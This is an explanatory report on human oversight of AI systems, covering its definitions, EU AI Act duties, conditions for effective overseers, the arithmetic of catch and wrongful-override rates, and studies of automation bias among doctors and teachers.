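# Human oversight of AI: what makes it effective, and how it can create false safety

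## What is human oversight of AI, and who must provide it?

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of watching an AI system while it is in use and stepping in to reduce the harm it may do. Governments rely on it heavily. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Ben Green's count of more than forty government policies in the United States that call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

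In the In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI*, the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues describe two imaginary hospitals that are short of staff and use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica automates the plans completely, while doctors at BetterTogether review each plan and may change it. Most patients would probably feel safer at BetterTogether, which raises the question of what the doctor's review adds.

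Human review may not improve accuracy. The In-Mind article supposes that DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors working alone get 80%. Out of 1,000 patients, DocBot is then wrong about 100. If the doctor corrects 40 of those errors (a 40% catch rate) but also changes 45 of the 900 correct diagnoses to wrong ones (a 5% wrongful override rate), BetterTogether makes five more errors than AutoMedica. The 40% and 5% are illustrative, but when an AI is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than nine times the wrongful override rate.

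Patients may also expect an explanation from the doctor, or a chance to have the plan changed. But the doctor may understand DocBot's results no better than the patient does, and the hospital may not have given the doctor authority to change them. Patients could still trust the hospital more because a doctor is there. "False safety" here means this gap between the protection people believe they have and the protection they get.

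### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Twenty researchers from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science developed this definition after a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025.

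"Deliberate" in that definition means that an organisation must name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice a strange dosage has done something useful, but that is not oversight in this sense. "Intervene" covers correcting a single output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior, and retraining or redesigning the AI.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three standards of effectiveness, each harder to meet than the one before. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection asks more, since the overseer has to recognise a bad output that the AI presents as a normal one. The most demanding standard is synergy, where the overseer rejects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together outperform either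 alone. BetterTogether's patients presumably imagine that they are getting synergy. (What an overseer needs in order to reach any of these standards is the subject of the next section.)

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The usual terms for people's roles in an AI's decisions describe their position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it, as at BetterTogether. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One working group at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed a remote overseer for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles refer critical situations to the overseer, who can change a route or put a vehicle into a safe state, but they make split-second decisions themselves.

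Human review may also come after the decision, when an affected person complains. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarise a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that lists this kind of review alongside approval and monitoring. A reviewer can then reverse the refusal of a loan or benefit, but can do much less for a patient who has already received the wrong treatment. Such review also depends on people knowing that something went wrong and having the means to complain.

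*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) includes two further terms. Humans are "out of the loop" when a system runs without their direct input or intervention, as at AutoMedica. "Human-in-command" describes people who decide how a system works at a high level but don't intervene in its individual decisions.

These labels simplify what happens in practice. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, because regulators tend to think of it that way. But they call this definition misleading because it hides the many other points at which people shape the result, such as the design of the screen that displays the output.

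### Layers and levels

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. Their example is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding.

| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find acute bleeding and give a diagnosis | Reduce the risks of diagnostic errors and workflow faults |
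| Technology | AI that highlights suspect regions and scores the probability of a bleed | Software that records diagnoses for audit or flags possible mistakes |
| People | Radiologists or emergency doctors who read the scan and decide on treatment | A senior radiologist who audits decisions, and a safety officer who watches the AI's performance over time |
| Organisation | Clinical protocols, the image archive, rules for using the AI | Time set aside for review, lines of communication, division of responsibilities |

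The layers consist of roles, and one person can hold a role in both. A radiologist who uses the AI to read a scan is working in the task layer. When the same radiologist notices that the AI has marked a harmless shadow as a bleed and overrides it, she is doing oversight. BetterTogether's doctors hold both roles, as do many professionals whose employers have simply added "check the AI" to an existing job.

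Human oversight usually needs at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as model drift, a decline in an AI's performance over time. A developer or safety officer can see drift in weeks of data, but a radiologist may never notice it in one day's scans. Detecting discrimination also requires many cases, because an overseer can learn very little from a single rejected applicant about whether the AI rejects one group more often than another. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the model.

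The levels depend on each other. In the CT example, a radiologist overrides a false alarm and reports it. If there are many such reports, a governance committee may restrict the AI to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it for some conditions and notify the vendor. An organisation with only the radiologist can correct the same error repeatedly without anyone fixing its cause.

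### Why people want a human there

In the definition by Gaube and colleagues, human oversight has one goal, reducing risk. People who call for human involvement often have other goals as well. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop may play and argue that lawmakers should state which one they intend.

The most familiar role is corrective, in which a human fixes plain errors, adjusts general recommendations to unusual situations, and counteracts bias. A human may also provide resilience by taking over or shutting the system down when it fails. In a justificatory role, the human gives reasons for a decision. A dignitary role protects the standing of the person affected, who may find it degrading to have a machine decide their fate. An accountability role gives the public and the courts somebody to hold responsible. The remaining four roles are to stand in for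 human values, to slow a process down, to preserve somebody's job, and to link the system to the people who use it.

In-Mind adds contestability, the chance to challenge a decision and perhaps change it. Some studies indicate that people find it easier to communicate with a human and think they might be able to persuade one.

These purposes call for different people and different powers. Someone responsible for shutting down a failing system needs quick reactions and a working stop control, but may never have to explain their actions. Hearing objections takes time, access to the reasons for the decision, and the authority to reverse it. A hospital or agency that writes "human oversight" into a policy without choosing among these purposes may achieve none of them.

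The best case for keeping a human where review does not improve accuracy, or even lowers it, comes from courts. A criminal sentence is an exercise of power by some members of a society over another, as well as a prediction that may be right or wrong. The defendant has a claim to be heard by someone who can be persuaded by an objection, must give reasons, and will answer for the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add that the person who judges must be someone who could in principle be in the defendant's position. No AI system can meet that condition, however accurate it becomes. A review of their work in the legal journal Jotwell connects the condition to the rule of law, which requires that anyone who dispenses justice can also be subject to the laws they apply.

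The argument that people deserve a human hearing doesn't depend on human review reducing errors, so evidence about catch rates doesn't refute it. But if a judge's review makes sentencing less accurate, some defendants will get a worse result because they had a human hearing, and society has to decide whether that is acceptable. The argument also doesn't support using a judge who signs whatever the machine proposes, because that judge hasn't heard the defendant. It seems much weaker for head scans, because a patient with a possible bleed mainly wants any bleed to be found, whether by a person or a machine.

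### What EU law requires

The AI Act takes the narrower view that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In-Mind criticises the Act for concentrating on this purpose, where evidence is limited, and neglecting the others. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, according to the legal definition quoted alongside *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

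Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

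- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

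This list doesn't require a person to approve every output, so AutoMedica might be able to comply by having staff watch DocBot and giving them the power to stop it, if that were proportionate to the risk. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

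According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. Employers must tell workers before using high-risk AI on them, and where a stand-alone system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people.

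In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the overseers can be employees who use the AI in their own work, or outsiders. Private end users have no oversight duty. She also notes that the Act's concept of oversight covers only some of the human involvement described above, because it concerns the period of use and requires an ability to intervene. A review that starts only after a complaint seems to fall outside it.

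None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows its own sector's rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by that date.

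If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model, and its customers may keep using it, without meeting the new requirements until someone significantly changes the design. But providers and deployers of AI intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

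## What does an overseer need in order to prevent harm?

To prevent harm reliably, an overseer must meet four conditions, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They derive these from the aim of reducing risk. Causal power means that the overseer can take some action that would avert the harm. Epistemic access means knowing that the risk exists and which action would avert it. Self-control means being able to carry the action through, and fitting intentions means wanting to. An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective in their sense.

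### Causal power

An overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For an AI that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that the workplace ignores by default.

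The grading of English school students in 2020 is a well-known example of overseers lacking power. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic and directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated instead. Ofqual designed a statistical model that combined teachers' grades and rankings with each school's past results. The model was simpler than most of today's AI but had the same oversight problem. According to Ofqual's *Emergency board minutes* (2020) for 29 July, it would lower 39% of the grades schools had submitted, leave 59% unchanged and raise 2%.

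According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the External Advisory Group that Ofqual set up had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The records mostly support this. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) describes a panel of experts whose job was "to advise on technical issues". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, confirmed to MPs that Ofqual alone made the decisions on the algorithm, in line with a ministerial direction (transcript in House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). But the advisory group's chair, Mike Cresswell, had more influence than an ordinary adviser. He attended Ofqual's board meeting of 13 May as a board member, and at that meeting the board delegated final decisions on the model to an executive director "in discussion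 with" him.

Good intentions did not prevent the harm. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity. Ofqual also knew in advance about some of the errors. Taylor told the MPs that Ofqual had spent much time on high-attaining students at low-performing schools, and that a valid judgment on them required a person. Ofqual left those cases to appeals after results day, and people reviewed few individual grades before then. After a public outcry, students received new grades based on what their schools had submitted.

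The advisers may also have lacked some expertise, which makes the case less clear-cut. Ashby and Witherspoon, writing for the Royal Statistical Society, complained that the group had too few independent external members. The society had offered two statisticians, but Ofqual would consider them only under a non-disclosure agreement that worried the society.

Overseers can also have power formally but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

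### Epistemic access

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effect each would have. This knowledge needn't be perfect. In some jobs it includes social or legal norms as well as technical facts.

Judges in Spain's Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R, which scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. The judge makes the final decision and presumably wants to protect people at risk. But according to the EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the score, and some followed it without evaluating it.

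The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had a very strong reason to intervene when flight-control software called MCAS unexpectedly pushed the nose down. But they hesitated or struggled to override it because they knew too little about it and had too little training. Knowledge and power are hard to separate in such an emergency, because a control is of little use to pilots who don't realize in time that it is the right one.

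### Self-control

Self-control means that overseers can choose any of the actions open to them and follow through. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take it away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Even with working controls, a clear display and a sincere wish to prevent accidents, this overseer will miss the moment to intervene. Sterz and colleagues do count quick reactions as self-controlled. In their view, a worker who slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has made a decision.

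Real cases are harder to classify as lapses of self-control or of intention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS reports that the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and that investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to ensure that she kept watch. Sterz and colleagues see the same ambiguity in "learned carelessness", where people gradually stop checking a reliable machine because nothing bad happens when they skip a check. The distinction matters because the employer has to change the task if people can't stay attentive, but look at motivation and incentives if they don't care to.

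### Fitting intentions

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of a university admission system who has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm by overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Conflicts of interest are probably a more common problem. Suppose a hiring manager must also check an AI for unfairness. If she can only correct an unfair shortlist by inviting candidates who look weaker, her duty as overseer conflicts with her goal of inviting the best. The EDPS describes an experiment on such conflicts, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce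 bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Some may not have recognised which recommendations were unfair, so their priorities may not fully explain the result.

### Are the four conditions enough?

Sterz and colleagues sum up their account in a formula: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge of their situation, and self-control. The racist admissions overseer meets all three conditions, and is therefore responsible without being effective. It also follows that an overseer who lacked power or knowledge isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent a harm, even if others blame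 them for it. (Legal responsibility may work differently, as Sterz and colleagues point out.)

Their definition makes the four conditions sufficient as well as necessary, while the EDPS calls them only necessary. Whether the conditions guarantee success depends on what "sufficient knowledge" means. If it means knowing whether each output is wrong and what to do about it, they do, but almost by definition, and no employer could check in advance that an overseer meets them. If it means what a well-trained professional normally knows, success is not guaranteed. The doctors at BetterTogether, the imaginary hospital in the previous section, could be well trained, rested, conscientious and free to change any plan, and still make more errors than the AI would alone.

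Sterz and colleagues can reply that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the context determines how much is enough, but they don't specify how much that is. The conditions therefore seem most useful for diagnosis, because an investigator can use them to decide where to look when oversight has failed. Finding out whether a particular arrangement will reduce errors requires measurement.

The definition concerns one person at a time, but most organisations divide the work. Several people can share responsibility if each has power, knowledge and self-control, but for simplicity Sterz and colleagues leave out the responsibility of groups. For example, a radiologist may see that an AI keeps misreading a certain kind of scan but be unable to retrain it, while a developer could retrain it but never sees the patients. Neither meets all four conditions for that fault, but together they can fix it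 if the radiologist's reports reach the developer.

Ofqual's case also looks like a failure of this kind. Schools knew their students, and some asked to submit evidence that their 2020 group was better than earlier ones. Ofqual could have adjusted the grades, but at the May meeting there were concerns about whether handling such evidence would be manageable and fair.

Even when two overseers each meet every condition, both may fail to act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. A team therefore also needs a way to get information to someone who can act on it, and agreement on who that is, neither of which is among the four conditions.

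### Five practical preconditions

Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions about monitoring, which has three preconditions, and intervention, which has two. The last column of the table gives invented examples of failures for the AI that checks head CT scans for bleeding.

| Precondition | Question to ask | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Do overseers get the relevant cues, in time? | The AI's confidence score sits in a log that radiologists can't open |
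| Overseers notice it | Can they pick out the cues that matter? | A warning appears among dozens of routine alerts |
| They interpret it correctly | Do they judge rightly how likely and how serious an error is? | A radiologist reads a score of 70 as a 70% chance of bleeding, which it isn't |
| They are able to act | Do they have the authority, skill, willingness and coordination? | Only the head of department may change a report, and she is away at night |
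| A workable intervention exists | Does some available action address the risk at a bearable cost? | The only option is to switch off the AI, which would double waiting times |

Monitoring corresponds to epistemic access, and intervention largely corresponds to causal power. Self-control and intentions are no longer listed separately, since lapses of attention and motivation can keep overseers from noticing cues, and willingness is part of being able to act. The list is less tidy philosophically but easier to use, because different people can fix the problems in different rows. For example, the provider decides which cues the system displays, while the hospital decides who may change a report at night.

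The same measure can help with some preconditions and hurt others. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must file a report after every override, they may leave an output in place even when they think it is wrong. Time pressure can limit both an overseer's understanding and their ability to act. An overseer with a few seconds to react may not understand a warning, and one with only a split second may also fail to press the override button in time.

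### What handover, error detection and synergy demand

How much of this an overseer needs depends on which of the previous section's three standards of success applies: taking over when the AI fails, recognising its bad outputs, or improving on what either the person or the AI achieves alone.

For a handover, the overseer must be aware enough of the situation to take control safely, and someone or something must signal when to do so. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will give that signal. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built in a way for it to hand control to a person. It may also register no problem, as in a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

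Designers can make handovers more dependable. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks this produced more accurate decisions. The person cannot catch errors in the cases the system decides alone, so the choice of probability matters a great deal.

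Overseers have to detect errors without any such signal. Their success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the particular overseer can detect it, and whether the available correction works. For the human and the AI to do better together than either would alone, overseers must also leave correct outputs unchanged. An organisation can judge whether they do this only by counting the correct outputs that they change to wrong ones.

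### Monitoring as signal detection

In psychology, signal detection theory describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

An overseer picks up cues from each output, such as an odd dosage or a conflict with the patient's history, and the cues add up to some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Some errors look fine, and some correct answers look strange. The theory separates two quantities:

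- Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the distance between the average suspicion that each group arouses, usually measured in standard deviations and written d′.
- The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious the overseer must be before overriding.

Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false alarm. When only two answers are possible, such as bleeding or no bleeding, the hit rate equals the catch rate and the false-alarm rate equals the wrongful override rate. With more possible answers, the hit rate can be higher than the catch rate, because an overseer may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one.

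An overseer who overrides AI outputs more readily catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. Telling staff to be more critical may have only this effect. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, they need to get better at telling the two apart, which takes better information or more skill. The share of errors caught is therefore nearly meaningless by itself, because someone who overrides every output in a two-answer task catches 100% of the errors but also makes every correct output wrong.

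An overseer's threshold can also change with the AI they oversee. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked pairs of faces selected by four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Reviewers accepted genuine matches at similar rates for all four, but the rate at which they accepted false matches differed significantly between algorithms. With one algorithm's pairs, they needed less evidence to accept a match. An organisation that replaces its AI can't assume that its overseers will perform as they did before.

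### When review adds more errors than it removes

The effect of review on accuracy depends on three numbers: the AI's error rate e, the catch rate h and the wrongful override rate f. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is e. Review removes a share e·h, the AI's errors that the overseer corrects. It adds a share (1 − e)·f, the correct outputs that the overseer spoils. The net gain in accuracy is therefore

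**e·h − (1 − e)·f**

and review helps only when this is above zero.

A reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs can increase the total number of errors. If the AI errs in 4% of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 200 of its 400 errors but adds 288 by overriding 3% of the 9,600 correct outputs, so the total rises from 400 to 488. If the AI errs in 10% of them, the same reviewer corrects 500 of 1,000 errors and adds 270, so the total falls to 770.

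| | AI errs 4% of the time | AI errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 400 | 1,000 |
| Errors removed | 200 | 500 |
| Errors added | 288 | 270 |
| Errors with review | 488 | 770 |

This reviewer breaks even when e equals f / (h + f), which is about 5.7%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the reviewer does more harm than good by this count. A hospital could therefore buy a better AI, keep the same staff and procedures, and turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing. The calculation assumes that h and f stay the same when the AI changes, but the face-recognition results suggest they may not. The next section covers how large the two rates are in practice.

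This reviewer does badly partly because they override too readily. If their suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for errors, a 50% catch rate and a 3% wrongful override rate imply that the curves' centres are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Suppose the reviewer distinguishes errors from correct outputs equally well but overrides only when much more suspicious. At the best threshold for an AI with a 4% error rate, they catch only about 23% of errors but spoil just 0.4% of correct outputs. Review then removes about 91 errors and adds about 41, leaving 350 instead of 488. The reviewer improves accuracy by intervening less, but anyone who looked only at the catch rate would conclude that oversight had become worse.

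### Weighing errors by their cost

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but they are seldom equally harmful. The EDPS contrasts banking, where wrongly flagging a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer, with breast-cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal.

We can allow for this by multiplying each part of the formula by the average harm per error. If A is the average harm from the AI errors that the overseer corrects and B is the average harm from the errors that the overseer introduces, the net benefit per decision is e·h·A − (1 − e)·f·B. With the 4% AI, review removes 200 errors and adds 288, so it is worthwhile if A is more than 1.44 times B. If the AI's errors are all missed bleeds, with a harm of 10 each, and the overseer's errors are all unnecessary follow-up scans, with a harm of 1 each, review reduces the total harm from 4,000 to 2,288, even though it increases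 the number of errors by 88.

Review can also reduce the number of errors while increasing their total cost. With the AI that has a 10% error rate, review removes 500 errors and adds 270. Suppose the AI's typical error is to hold up a legitimate payment, and the overseer's is to release a fraudulent one, which costs twice as much. Review then saves 500 units of cost and adds 540.

When an AI makes both kinds of error, it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of output. A hospital might find it worthwhile to have a doctor recheck every scan the AI calls clear but not every scan it flags, or the reverse.

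The overseer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads fields such as amounts from financial documents. Let q be the probability that the software has read a field correctly, r the probability of an error after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. Review lowers the expected loss only if

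**q < 1 − r − c/L**

If a review costs €1 and leaves a 1% chance of error, a field where a mistake costs €100 is worth reviewing whenever the software is less than 98% likely to be right. Where a mistake costs €10, the cut-off drops to 89%. With a single confidence threshold for all fields, reviewers would therefore check some fields unnecessarily and skip others that are worth checking.

If all errors cause the same loss, the rule also limits how much review can cost in the worked example. With the 10% AI, q is 90% and r is 7.7%, so review is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 2.3% of the loss from an error. With the 4% AI, r is 4.88%, which is higher than the error rate without review, so review would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

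## How often do experts catch an AI's errors?

When an AI gives doctors a wrong answer in an experiment, they typically still reach the right one in between a fifth and two-thirds of cases. This range is at best a rough guide, because it comes from a handful of small studies on different tasks. It is also hard to interpret, because few researchers also report how often doctors wrongly override the AI, and fewer still measure how well the same people do without it.

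### An AI that gets worse during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good AI stops working. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

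Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the participants' involvement lowered the score by about nine percentage points. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its single error, and even 10% is high for an AI that is nearly always right.

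In the other three blocks, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. The unaided baseline comes from the half of participants who gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and it showed no significant change across the four blocks. The wrong advice therefore seems to have made participants do worse. The recordings hadn't become harder, and the mismatched pictures alone can't explain the fall in the last block, because participants saw the same pictures when they judged unaided.

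Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves. It made no difference overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The AI was always wrong by then, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

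The 13-point gap in the last block could easily be chance. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. The result therefore doesn't show that judging first is harmful, but it does make a large benefit unlikely in that block, where participants most needed one.

Very few participants realised what was happening. After the experiment, 12.5% (six people) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked explicitly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while participants became less confident in their own diagnoses. (The next section discusses why experts may doubt themselves before they doubt the machine.)

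Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, most of them not cardiologists. Experience had no detectable effect on the results, but a moderate effect would be hard to detect with so few experienced participants. Participants also had no access to the patient or to other test results. Few real systems fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A slower or more erratic decline would probably be harder to spot in a single session, but a hospital would have more time and more people to spot it.

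### Errors in plain sight

Heart sounds are difficult to judge, so perhaps the participants couldn't tell that the AI was wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a task that removes most of this difficulty. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked all of them for their own mark. The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark, on average.

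| Suggested mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22% when the mark was too harsh, after adjusting for differences in the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The raw difference in the table is 0.2 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks they found no significant difference between the labels, but the confidence interval runs from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

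Seeing a wrong mark affected teachers' grading more than whether the mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague. The suggested mark was always three points off. When teachers thought it came from a colleague, their own marks were still off by 1.38 points (46% of the original error) in the harsh version and 1.93 points (64%) in the lenient version. They left this much of a colleague's error uncorrected even with the answer key in front of them, which suggests that excessive trust in AI does not fully explain poor oversight.

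Some of that gap may not be error. Teachers may have given credit for effort or decided that some answers deserved more points than others. Several wrote that grading has to take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so we don't know how close to 8 or 2 they would have come without one. Because no teacher saw a correct suggestion, the experiment can't measure how often teachers would override one.

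The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some groups overlap. If the pattern is real, employers may be making a mistake when they pick the most technically confident people as overseers.

### Comparing bad advice with good advice, and with none

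Doctors can be misled by an AI's errors even after training in its use. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the trial registration reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

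Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%.

The raw gap between these averages is 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's headline result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjustment uses a statistical model to estimate how big the gap would be if the two groups were alike in the respects the model takes into account. If the physicians who got flawed advice happened to be slightly stronger to begin with, for instance, the raw gap would understate the harm and the adjusted gap would be larger. Such chance imbalances are common with 22 people in each group. The adjustment also widened the gap in the share of cases where the physician's first-choice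 diagnosis was correct, from 14.4 points (90.5% versus 76.1%) to 18.3.

Both versions average over all six patients, but the AI's advice was flawed for only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the flawed cases was about 23 points in the overall score and 29 points in first-choice diagnoses. Physicians would then still have put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Some of them probably never read the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

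In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians did worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice than when it gave them good advice. The trial can't show whether bad advice made them do worse than they would have with no chatbot. Part of the difference may have come from good advice raising the other group's scores.

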